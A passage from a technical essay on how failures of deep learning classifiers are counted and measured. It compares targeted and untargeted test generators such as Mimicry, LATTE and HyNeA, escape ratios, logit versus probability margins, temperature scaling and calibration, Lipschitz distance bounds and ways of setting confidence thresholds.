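A tester who has no specific harm in mind can choose the runner-up as the target, meaning the class that the network scores second highest on the seed. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called Mimicry that does this. Mimicry generates a seed image of the starting class, checks that the network labels it correctly, and identifies the runner-up. It uses the runner-up because that class indicates where the network is unsure, for example when the network gives a handwritten 5 some probability of being a 6. It then generates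 the latent code of an image from the runner-up class and blends it with the seed's code in varying proportions, looking for inputs on the boundary between the two classes. It can switch targets during the search if another class turns out to be closer.

The tester can also pick a class at random. LATTE does this when it samples images to steer towards, giving every class except the seed's an equal chance. With 10,000 attempts per seed, this amounts to trying every class in turn. Each wrong class gets about 1,100 attempts in a ten-class problem, but only about ten on the full ImageNet.

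A tester who tries every wrong class as the target can report the result for the easiest one, which shows whether the network can be made to misclassify the input, or for the hardest, which shows whether it can be made to output every wrong class.

These rules can give very different success rates for the same network. Take five photographs of cats and a network whose other classes are fox, dog and rabbit. Suppose that, within a fixed number of attempts, a tool can reach the following classes if it aims at them:

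| Seed | Wrong classes within reach | Runner-up on the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox, dog | fox |
| 2 | fox | fox |
| 3 | dog | fox |
| 4 | fox, dog, rabbit | dog |
| 5 | none | dog |

The success rate then depends on the target:

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Easiest class for each seed | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Runner-up | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Random class, on average | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Hardest class for each seed | 1 of 5 (20%) |

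A tester who tries every wrong class in turn could report either 7 successes in 15 attempts or 4 successful seeds out of 5. The success rate for randomly chosen targets always lies between the rates for the hardest and easiest targets. The rate for runner-up targets also lies in that range, but it can be above or below the random rate. The runner-up isn't always the best choice of target. For seed 3, fox has the second-highest score on the original photograph, but the tool's edits can only change the label to "dog".

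An untargeted search accepts any wrong label, so in theory it should do as well as a search for the easiest class. Carlini and colleagues warn that it sometimes does worse in practice. Many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another class. Because these searches differ, Carlini and colleagues recommend using both and stating which one produced each result.

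### Changing the label and reaching the target

An ImageNet experiment by Weissl and colleagues (2026) shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. They compare their own tool, HyNeA, with GIFTbench and Mimicry. HyNeA steers a diffusion model towards a target class by adjusting a small network attached to the model, while keeping the picture close to the original. GIFTbench also uses a diffusion model, but it recombines latent codes and adds noise to them without aiming at any class.

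The comparison used ten ImageNet classes: goldfish, three kinds of shark, two kinds of ray, cock, hen, teddy bear and pizza. The plan was to collect ten test images per class from each tool, for each of three classifiers. Weissl and colleagues then measured how often the label changed, and used the escape ratio to check whether the new label was the intended one. For *N* test images, the escape ratio is

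$$\text{escape ratio} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, \hat{y}(x'_i) \notin \{c_1(x_i),\, c_2(x_i)\} \,\big]$$

where $x_i$ is the original image, $x'_i$ is the test image made from it, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two classes that scored highest on the original. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Since $c_1$ is the original label, a label that changes without escaping must change to the runner-up. The last column shows the share of images whose label changed to the runner-up, which is the label-change rate minus the escape ratio.

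| Classifier | Tool | Label changed | Escape ratio | Reached the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | HyNeA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Mimicry | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| | GIFTbench | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | HyNeA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Mimicry | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| | GIFTbench | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| ViT-L-16 | HyNeA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Mimicry | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
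| | GIFTbench | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Under the untargeted criterion, GIFTbench beats Mimicry on all three classifiers and ties with HyNeA. If only misclassification as the runner-up class counts, GIFTbench comes last on all three. Mimicry's targeted success rate also varies widely between classifiers, from 0.30 to 0.83, so the rate for one network is a poor guide to the rate for another.

GIFTbench was not designed to hit a particular class, so it would be unfair to count its escape ratios as a defect. All three tools also had stopping rules based on a changed prediction, whatever the new label. GIFTbench supports only two of the ten classes, teddy bear and pizza. Ten images of each would make 20 per classifier, and the ratios fit a sample of about that size, since 0.84 is 16 out of 19 and 0.75 is 15 out of 20. The other tools also worked on classes with close relatives, such as cock and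 hen, where the runner-up was probably easier to reach.

HyNeA's developers ran the comparison. Some of them had also worked on Mimicry and GIFTbench, so they knew the rival tools well. They replaced Mimicry's search objectives with HyNeA's to make the comparison fairer, so the results are for a modified version of Mimicry.

### What the escape ratio misses

Because an unchanged label doesn't count as an escape, a tool that did nothing would have a perfect escape ratio of 0.00. Mimicry came close to this when Weissl and colleagues tested the tools on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, using a version of the ratio that counts unintended changes to other facial attributes. Mimicry's ratio was 0.01 and HyNeA's was 0.11, but Mimicry had changed the intended attribute in only 1 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for HyNeA. The researchers point out that Mimicry's low ratio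 doesn't reflect better control.

The ratio also treats the runner-up as the target, so if a tester steers a cat image towards "rabbit" when the runner-up is fox, every success counts as an escape. Nor does the ratio record which classes the escaped images were assigned to, so 84 escapes to a single class look the same as 84 escapes to different classes.

Readers also need to check which formula a paper uses. The 2026 paper presents its escape ratio as identical to Mimicry's, but the original Mimicry paper counts an image as escaped if the seed's class is no longer among the two classes that score highest on the *test image*. Suppose cat scored highest on the seed and fox second, and the test image produces output D from the previous section, with 0.46 for fox, 0.44 for dog and 0.05 for cat. D has not escaped by the 2026 formula, because its label, "fox", is one of the seed's top two classes.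 It has escaped by the original formula, because cat is no longer in the test image's top two.

The original paper gives Mimicry an escape ratio of 0.07 on ImageNet, far below the 0.52 in the later comparison. Both tested a WideResNet-50 classifier, but the two ratios can't be compared because the formulas and search objectives differed, two of the ten classes were different, and Mimicry had up to 15,000 predictions per image instead of about 2,700.

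### The case against naming a target

A tester can only name errors that somebody has thought of. Probably no one at Google had listed "skier labelled as mountain" as a risk before it happened. A test that counts only one wrong class discards every other error it finds, including ones that may be worse. In the ImageNet comparison, a strict runner-up criterion would have discarded at least three quarters of the changed labels that GIFTbench produced.

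Testers can avoid some of this loss by recording the predicted class of every failure, whatever the target was. They can then count the errors for any pair of classes without running more tests. But a low count for a pair is weak evidence of safety if the search did not target that pair. A tester who needs to know whether malware can pass as benign should search for that error directly.

Targeting can also require more searching. Covering every wrong class takes nine searches per seed for ten digits and 999 for ImageNet. A tester who wants results for every pair of classes in both directions has 90 pairs to cover for digits and 999,000 for ImageNet. Complete coverage is unrealistic for classifiers with many classes, so the tester has to choose a few pairs that matter.

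HyNeA hit its target every time in the comparison and also needed the fewest predictions from the classifier. It averaged between 17 and 25 per test image, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry and between 280 and 700 for GIFTbench. It needed fewer because it has access to the classifier's internals and can calculate which changes will raise the target's score, while the other two tools use only the classifier's outputs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that aiming at a class takes few predictions in general. HyNeA's advantage in running time was much smaller, at 64 to 98 seconds per image against 109 to 121 for Mimicry.

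### Counting distinct wrong classes

Some testers want to know how many different mistakes a network can make, without deciding in advance which ones matter. Duan and colleagues measure this in their tests of LATTE by counting the distinct wrong labels that each seed leads to and averaging over all seeds. They call the result failure diversity:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\{\hat{y}(x') : x' \text{ made from seed } i,\; \hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\}\big|$$

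For the five cat photographs above, a tool that reached every class within its range would score (2 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 0) / 5 = 1.4 out of a possible 3. A tool that found a thousand images labelled "fox" from each of the first two seeds, and nothing else, would score 0.4.

Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with Mimicry and with SINVAD, an older tool that searches latent codes by adding random noise. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet, with 100 seeds and 10,000 test images per seed. LATTE had the highest failure diversity for all six networks they tested, as expected from the tools' designs, because LATTE spreads its attempts over all the other classes while Mimicry concentrates on the runner-up. The result confirms that steering toward many classes produces a wider range of errors, but it doesn't show that LATTE is better for testing a specific pair of classes.

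The number of distinct classes also tends to rise with the number of failures, so a tool can score higher just by finding more failures. Duan and colleagues corrected for this in separate tests, where a failure meant that two networks disagreed about an image. They drew the same number of failures from each tool before counting the distinct pairs of labels, and LATTE still had the most. They do not report a similar correction for the count per seed.

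Poor images can also produce a wide spread of labels. In the original Mimicry paper, Weissl and colleagues warn that adding noise can do this simply by degrading the images. With LATTE, a seed may move so far towards another class that its true class changes. Duan and colleagues limit this risk by moving seeds only three tenths of the way in their main tests, after finding that images started to resemble the other class beyond the halfway point.

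Even with good images, the count doesn't distinguish common errors from rare ones or harmful errors from trivial ones. A seed that produces 9,999 foxes and one dog scores the same as one that produces 5,000 of each. A table of how often each class is misclassified as each other class contains this information. A tester can read from it both the variety of errors and the count for any named pair.

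## On what scale should the margin be measured?

The margins of the four cat outputs were differences between probabilities, while Carlini and Wagner's κ is a difference between logits. The leading class is always the same on both scales, but the size of its lead can differ, so the choice of scale can change which wrong answers count as confident failures.

### From logits to probabilities

Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so the total cancels when we compare two classes. If the logit of class *i* exceeds that of class *j* by *g*, then

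$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_j}} = e^{g}$$

A gap of 2 means that one class is about 7.4 times as probable as the other, whatever scores the remaining classes have. The difference between the two probabilities does depend on the remaining classes:

$$p_i - p_j = p_i\,(1 - e^{-g})$$

With exactly two classes, $p_i = e^g/(e^g + 1)$, and the difference becomes

$$p_i - p_j = \frac{e^g - 1}{e^g + 1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

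A gap of 2 then gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and a margin of 0.76. No network can turn a gap of 2 into a larger margin, because any further classes only take probability away from the leader. The top-two margin is smallest when all the other classes tie for second place. With *K* classes it is then

$$\frac{e^g - 1}{e^g + K - 1}$$

For 1,000 classes and a gap of 2, the leading class has a probability of 0.0073, each of the others has 0.0010, and the margin is about 0.006. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps.

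| Logit gap | 2 classes | 10 classes, the rest tied | 1,000 classes, the rest tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.96 |

On ImageNet, a logit gap of 2 between the top two classes can give a probability margin anywhere from 0.006 to 0.76, depending on the other classes' logits. Real outputs usually fall between these extremes. To guarantee a margin of 0.5, the logit gap has to be at least 1.1 with two classes, 2.4 with ten and 6.9 with a thousand.

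The two scales can also rank a pair of outputs differently. Take two more edited cat photographs, with the classes in the usual order of cat, fox, dog and rabbit:

- E: 0.39, 0.60, 0.005, 0.005
- F: 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20

The network wrongly predicts fox in both E and F. E has the larger probability margin, 0.21 against 0.20, but F has the larger logit margin, 0.69 against 0.43. In E, the network gives almost no probability to two classes and splits the rest between fox and one other class. In F, fox is twice as probable as any rival but has well under half of the total probability.

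A logit margin therefore suits a tester who wants to know how decisively one class beats another. A probability margin of δ also requires the winner to have a probability of at least δ, so it is closer to what people usually mean by a confident answer. But the probability margin barely changes once the logit gap is large. With two classes, doubling the logit gap from 5 to 10 only raises the probability margin from 0.987 to 0.9999.

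### Changing the margin without changing the label

Both scales have the weakness that dividing all of a network's logits by the same positive number, called the temperature *T*, changes the margins even though the logits keep their order and every label stays the same. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call classifiers that differ only in this way equivalent, since they make the same decision on every input. For example, a temperature of 2 shrinks a logit gap of 2 to 1 and lowers the two-class probability margin from 0.76 to 0.46, so an error with that margin no longer counts as confident at δ = 0.5.

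At a low enough temperature, every wrong answer that isn't an exact tie becomes a confident failure for any δ below 1, and at a high enough temperature none does. Networks that agree on the label of every image can therefore have anywhere from zero confident failures to as many as the full untargeted count.

The choice of scale matters because training affects the size of the logits. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that the gap between the two highest logits was smaller in networks trained on deliberately perturbed images to make them more robust than in ordinary networks. If the gap is also smaller when the robust networks are wrong, a fixed logit threshold will count fewer of their errors as confident, even when they make as many errors as ordinary networks.

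So if two networks have different numbers of confident failures at the same δ, the difference may come from their errors or only from the scale of their logits. Testers can at least show whether one network makes more mistakes by also reporting the untargeted counts.

Changing a network's temperature divides every logit margin by the same number, so the most confident error stays the most confident. With more than two classes, the order of probability margins can change. At a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the logits, E's margin rises to 0.41 and F's to 0.43, so F overtakes E. The ranking of images by highest probability can also change. At a temperature of 0.2, fox has a probability of 0.90 in E and 0.91 in F, although E started well ahead. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, write that temperature doesn't affect the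 ranking of confidence scores, but across images this is guaranteed only with two classes.

### Calibration

One way to choose a temperature is to make the probabilities match how often the network is right. A network is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent are correct. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort a network's predictions by confidence, divide them into *m* groups, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

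$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\,\big|$$

Here $B_j$ is the *j*th group and *n* is the number of predictions. If a network is right 70 per cent of the time in every group but its average confidence is 20 points higher in each, the error is 0.20.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. An engineer fits a single temperature on labelled photographs kept out of training, then divides all later logits by it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method for neural networks, after finding that their confidence did not match their accuracy. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, which flattens its probabilities, and an underconfident one needs a temperature below 1. The correction keeps the classes in the same order, so it cannot reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*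 (2026) points out.

For years, studies usually found that networks were overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were systematically underconfident on ImageNet. They compared these with three older designs, ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, so if it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was only about 77 per cent. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016. The Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 per cent, but had a smaller calibration error of 0.038, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.021.

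More recent results also vary by model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text, are underconfident. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) used a temperature of 1.1 for DINOv2-B, a general-purpose vision model, which implies slight overconfidence. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tests medical models that combine images and text. One of them, a version of CLIP that grades diabetic damage in eye photographs, had a calibration error of 4.40 percentage points, which a correction method reduced to 2.96.

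Suppose two binary classifiers each make an error with a logit gap of 2. Both margins are 0.76 before correction. If the first classifier is overconfident and needs a temperature of 2, its corrected margin is 0.46. If the second is underconfident and needs a temperature of 0.5, its corrected margin is 0.96. At δ = 0.5, only the second error is still a confident failure.

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before looking for high-confidence errors, so that the errors would not be artefacts of poor calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks before temperature scaling and again after it, to remove differences in their general tendency to be overconfident or underconfident. Temperature scaling seems the best available practice for a tester who wants to apply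 one probability threshold to several networks.

Hekler and colleagues checked only the probability of the winning class, though, so their results don't show that the gap to the runner-up is meaningful. Calibration also describes averages over a set of predictions. At a confidence of 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated network gets about 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and a test generator that searches for errors will return those 100 errors far more often than the 900 correct answers.

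A temperature fitted on ordinary photographs may also be wrong for the images that testers make. Hekler and colleagues fitted theirs on clean ImageNet images, then applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. For EVA, temperature scaling increased calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels. The corruptions had already partly offset the network's original underconfidence by raising its confidence relative to its accuracy, so temperature scaling made it overconfident. For ConvNeXt, the corrections helped on a newly collected version of ImageNet but hurt on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an older network misclassified them. Temperature scaling could likewise worsen calibration on strongly edited test images.

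### Margins that ignore the scale

Another solution is to divide the margin by a second difference between logits, so that any common factor cancels. Croce and Hein do this in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that they designed to run without manual tuning.

They had a practical reason. Many attacks decide how to change each pixel by calculating a gradient, the rate at which a measure of error changes with that pixel. If a network's logits are very large, its probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein ran a standard attack on a CIFAR-10 network for which this happened at almost every pixel, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the estimate of the network's robustness much more accurate without changing its decisions.

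Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio. Let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the highest and third-highest logits. The ratio is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The difference of logits ratio is positive when the network is wrong, and its numerator is the true-class margin in logits. The ratio doesn't change if all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number or if the same number is added to all of them. The formula needs at least three classes. AutoAttack's version for a named target class needs at least four because it also uses the fourth-highest logit.

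The ratio works well for guiding a search, but it would be a poor definition of a confident failure. The table shows the ratio for the earlier cat outputs, along with a variant that has the top-two margin in the numerator.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two margin in probabilities | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Top-two margin in logits | 0.02 | 1.54 | 2.89 | 0.04 |
| Difference of logits ratio | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
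| Variant with the top-two margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

Croce and Hein's ratio is higher for D than for C, in which fox has a probability of 0.90. The ratio equals 1 whenever the true class has the third-highest score, whatever the margin.

The variant ranks these four outputs sensibly but fails on others. If fox has a probability of 0.28 and the other three classes have 0.24 each, the variant reaches its maximum of 1 because second and third place are tied, even though the network is close to guessing. Because the variant ignores scale, it gives an almost flat set of scores the same value as a sharply peaked one with the same proportions.

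### From a margin to a distance

The scale of the logits also cancels if the tester divides the margin by the network's sensitivity to changes in the image. The result is a distance in pixel values.

The relevant sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, *L*. If two images are a distance *d* apart, the network's lists of logits for them are at most *Ld* apart. When a list of logits moves by a distance *r*, the gap between any two of them changes most if one rises by $r/\sqrt{2}$ and the other falls by the same amount, which changes the gap by $\sqrt{2}\,r$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the resulting bound. If *M* is the top-two margin in logits, the label cannot change within a distance of

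$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature divides *M* and *L* by the same number, so this distance stays the same.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show how misleading a margin can be without the Lipschitz constant. On one CIFAR-10 image, they compared an ordinary network, ResNet-56, with one built to have a constant of 1. ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The second network's label was guaranteed not to change within about 0.24, which implies a logit margin of 0.34. Its margin was therefore 30 times smaller, yet its label was stable over more than three times the distance. By the same formula, the constant of ResNet-56 must be at least about 100.

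The top-two margin sets a minimum on how far the input must move before its label could change, while the true-class margin sets a minimum on how far it must move before the network could give the right answer. If D came from a network with a constant of 1, its label might change to "dog" after a distance of 0.03, but the network could not correctly answer "cat" within 1.57. Testers can tighten these minimums by using a separate sensitivity bound for each pair of classes, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does. Separate bounds also suit targeted failures, since the score for fox may overtake the score for cat more easily than the score for rabbit can.

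A related result sets a minimum distance between a confident failure and its seed. On the seed, the true class leads every other class by at least the seed's margin, $M_0$. For a confident failure, the wrong class has to close that gap and then build its own lead of δ, so the two images must be at least

$$\frac{M_0 + \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

apart, with δ measured in logits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove an equivalent inequality and use it to detect altered images. With a constant of 1 and a seed margin of 0.34, any wrong label requires a distance of at least 0.24, and a wrong label with a margin of 0.34 requires at least 0.48. A stricter δ thus raises the minimum distance from the seed, and with it the risk that the image no longer shows what the seed showed.

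*L* is hard to find. Engineers can calculate an upper bound by multiplying the constants of a network's layers, but Brau and colleagues note that the result is usually far too high, which makes the guaranteed distance tiny. Standard transformers have no finite constant, because the sensitivity of their attention layers has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the sensitivity near each image. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every altered image they tested within the permitted distance, but the mathematical guarantee covered only 62 to 82 per cent of them. An estimate that is too low overstates the distance, so a tester should not present an estimated distance as guaranteed.

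### The probability of the true class

Some researchers use the probability of the true class without comparing it with that of another class. Corbière and colleagues proposed it as a measure of whether a prediction can be trusted. They show that a value above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is correct. Between 1/*K* and 1/2, as in the Foolbox examples, the prediction can be correct or wrong.

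A misclassified input can have a higher true-class probability than a correctly classified one. Cat has a probability of 0.48 in A, where the network is wrong, but only 0.30 in the Foolbox example that the network labelled correctly. A margin over the true class avoids this problem because it is positive only when another class scores higher than the true class.

The ambiguous range grows with the number of classes. It is empty with two, runs from 0.25 to 0.5 with four, and from 0.001 to 0.5 with ImageNet's 1,000. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *TCPα* that no threshold can separate right from wrong predictions inside this range. Corbière and colleagues accept this in theory but found very little overlap between right and wrong predictions on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because modern networks are overconfident and rarely produce middling probabilities. If so, the overlap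 could be larger in the underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues describe, and raising the temperature could increase it in any network with more than two classes.

Corbière and colleagues also define a ratio, the true class's probability divided by that of the predicted class. It equals 1 for every correct answer and is lower for every wrong one. When the predicted class's logit exceeds the true class's by *g*, the ratio is $e^{-g}$, so it is the logit margin on a different scale. Requiring a ratio of at most 0.5 is the same as requiring a logit margin of at least 0.69.

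Singh and colleagues criticise the ratio because errors near the boundary score almost as high as correct answers. A, for example, scores 0.98. This is a problem for them because they want to train a second network to recognise mistakes. A tester who knows the true class can see that A is wrong, and the 0.98 correctly shows that it was only narrowly wrong.

### Movement of a single logit

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use "confidence" for something different again. Their tool, Detect, uses an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control one visible attribute, such as the shape of the eyebrows. Detect changes one setting at a time and records how far the logit of a chosen class *t* moves. In the experiments on irrelevant features, a change counted if

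$$|z_t(x') - z_t(x)| > 0.4\,|z_t(x)|$$

where *x* is the image before the edit and *x′* the image after it. This compares one class's score on two images, whereas a margin compares two classes' scores on one image.

Detect's criterion can therefore be met without any error. Suppose an edit lowers the logit for cat from 10 to 5.9 while fox, the runner-up, stays at 3. The shift of 4.1 exceeds the threshold of 4, but the network still classifies the image as a cat. An error can also occur without meeting the criterion. If cat falls from 5.0 to 4.9 while fox rises from 4.8 to 5.2, the label changes even though the cat logit has shifted by only 0.1.

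The threshold is a share of the original logit, so multiplying all the logits by a constant makes no difference, but adding a constant does. If every logit in the first example were 10 higher, the probabilities would stay the same, but the threshold would rise to 8 and the same edit would no longer count. With several classes, the zero point of a logit is arbitrary, so 40 per cent of its value has no fixed meaning.

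The problem does not arise in one of Detect's main experiments, in which classifiers labelled faces as wearing glasses or not. The classifiers had a single logit for this label, and its sign determined the answer. That logit is already a margin between "glasses" and "no glasses", with the boundary at zero, so a fall of 40 per cent means that the edit moved it two fifths of the way to the boundary.

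Chen and colleagues use the criterion to find features that influence a network when they shouldn't. They tested two classifiers that were both more than 99 per cent accurate at recognising glasses. Among the settings that repeatedly caused large shifts, 65 per cent controlled something relevant to glasses in the first network and 41 per cent in the second. The rest controlled features such as lighting or face width. These results show what the networks rely on, but they don't count wrong labels. To find wrong labels, Detect uses a separate criterion that requires the predicted class to change.

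## How is the margin threshold set?

After choosing a formula and a scale for the margin, a tester still has to pick a value for δ. Some published thresholds are round numbers researchers chose by intuition, others come from trial runs, and some papers don't give the value. A tester can instead derive δ from the network's correct answers, from the system that will use the network, or from how much the network's outputs vary between computers.

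### Round numbers

A round number such as 0.5 or 0.9 is simple, and papers that use the same one are easier to compare. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, used such numbers in their attack, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, which builds on DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a label. DeepFool's images often barely cross the decision boundary. In one example, the network gave an altered photograph of a goose a probability of 48.57 per cent for "albatross" and 48.51 per cent for "goose".

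Labib and colleagues therefore added a minimum confidence. Their attack keeps changing the image until the network gives the target class at least that probability, or until it has taken 100 steps. The main experiments used a minimum of 0.95. They explain that confidence was otherwise only about 0.5, but this doesn't justify choosing 0.95 in particular. In a separate comparison, they started at 0.5, which they call intuitively acceptable, and raised the minimum by 0.2 at a time, an increment they describe as arbitrary.

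A minimum confidence of 0.95 guarantees a top-two margin of at least 0.90, and a minimum of 0.70 guarantees at least 0.40, but a minimum of 0.5 guarantees only that no other class scores higher. The same threshold can be harder to meet for one network than for another that makes the same decisions with a different softmax temperature.

### Trial runs

Nearly every wrong answer counts as a failure if the threshold is too low, and none does if it is too high, but a short trial can find a value in between. Sorokin and Friedl (2026) chose a threshold this way in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. Their tool, ISU-Test, renders pictures of a car's interior and searches for scenes that a model describes wrongly.

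A caption has no single correct wording, so the researchers compared each one with a reference caption built from the known contents of the scene. A caption failed if its similarity to the reference was 0.65 or less. They say they chose this value empirically, from preliminary experiments, and give no further reason. Choosing a similarity cut-off raises the same problem as choosing a margin between classes.

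They also reported failure rates at other thresholds. The table shows the percentage of scenes that failed, for scenes found by ISU-Test and for random scenes. A lower threshold is stricter here, because the caption has to be further from the reference to fail.

| Similarity threshold | GPT-5-Chat, ISU-Test | GPT-5-Chat, random | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ISU-Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
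| 0.8 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 87.5 |
| 0.7 | 88.0 | 72.3 | 58.3 | 27.5 |
| 0.6 | 36.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

Their results have no row for 0.65, the threshold they chose. For GPT-5-Chat, 0.65 falls where the rate changes fastest, so the rate there could be anywhere between 88 and 36 per cent. The threshold also affects ISU-Test's advantage over random scenes, which for GPT-5-Chat is negligible at 0.8 and sevenfold at 0.5. A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing such results can make the tool look more or less effective, even unintentionally. It is safer to run the trials on separate images and use them to fix the threshold before the main experiment.

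### The network's correct answers

A tester can also derive δ from the network under test. The tester runs ordinary labelled photographs through the network and records the margin for each one it classifies correctly. If δ is the tenth percentile of these margins, a wrong answer counts as confident when its margin is at least as large as those of the lowest tenth of correct answers.

Setting δ at a percentile removes the temperature problem for logit margins. Dividing all the logits by the same number divides the margins and δ by that number too, so the same errors still count as confident. An alarm that flagged every output with a margin below δ would flag about 10 per cent of correct answers and still miss every confident failure.

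The drawback is that each network gets its own standard. Suppose the tenth percentile is 0.8 logits for one network and 3 for another. An error with a margin of 2 then counts as confident only for the first. That is reasonable if the second network simply produces larger logits. But if its margins are larger because it separates the classes better, some of its errors don't count as confident even though they would for a weaker network. The margins alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

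The tenth percentile is also a convention, and the fifth or twentieth would be just as defensible. The photographs should come from outside the training set, because networks tend to have larger margins on images they have trained on. Logits are usually the better scale for this method because many correct answers have probability margins close to 1, and a threshold set at a high percentile would leave almost no room above it.

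### The cut-off in a deployed system

Some systems act on a prediction only if the network's confidence reaches a cut-off, and otherwise pass the image to a person. The same cut-off is a clearly justified threshold for testing, because the system would act only on errors made with at least that much confidence.

Such cut-offs usually apply to the highest probability, not to a margin. If a system acts when its highest probability is at least 0.8, δ = 0.6 includes every error on which it acts, but also includes an output of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, which the system would pass to a person. Testing with the system's own rule is simpler and more accurate than translating it into a margin.

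This method works only if the tester knows which system will use the network and what its cut-off is, but a network may serve several products with different cut-offs, and operators can change a cut-off after testing. If a system acts on every prediction, its cut-off is effectively zero, so the tester counts every wrong label as a failure.

### A floor above the noise

A network's scores can vary slightly from one computer to another, so a wrong label with a tiny margin may disappear when the same network runs elsewhere. A tester who wants others to reproduce the failures can set δ just above this variation. This threshold separates stable errors from unstable ones, but does not measure how much harm they would do.

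Rounding is one cause. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied this with a simple two-class classifier that adds up 1,000 products. They used an input exactly on the boundary, where the total should be zero. Over 1,000 identical runs, the total varied by up to 0.9 billionths in either direction, which was enough to change the label. A shift of less than a billionth away from the boundary was enough to stop the changes in real runs, and a shift of 2.4 billionths stopped them for every order of addition they simulated. The variation was larger with less precise number formats.

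Rounding seems to matter very little for image classifiers that use 32-bit numbers. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) tested software that prepares networks to run on phones and servers. Rane converted four ImageNet classifiers and a text classifier and compared every label with the original network's, using 7,854 photographs for the image classifiers. None of the 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers changed any label.

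Compression changes far more labels. To make networks smaller and faster, engineers often replace 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers. In four of Rane's image classifiers, this conversion changed 2.42 to 4.07 per cent of the labels, although accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original. In a typical case, the original network labelled a dog "golden retriever" with a probability of 0.14, against 0.12 for "cocker spaniel". After compression, "cocker spaniel" had the higher probability, at 0.16 against 0.12.

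Accuracy hides such changes because they cancel out. One compressed version of ResNet-50 corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before an update and incorrectly after it, which here is 1.5 per cent. About 320 labels changed, so roughly 104 must have gone from one wrong class to another. Those images remain untargeted failures, but the changes could raise or lower a tester's count for one particular wrong class.

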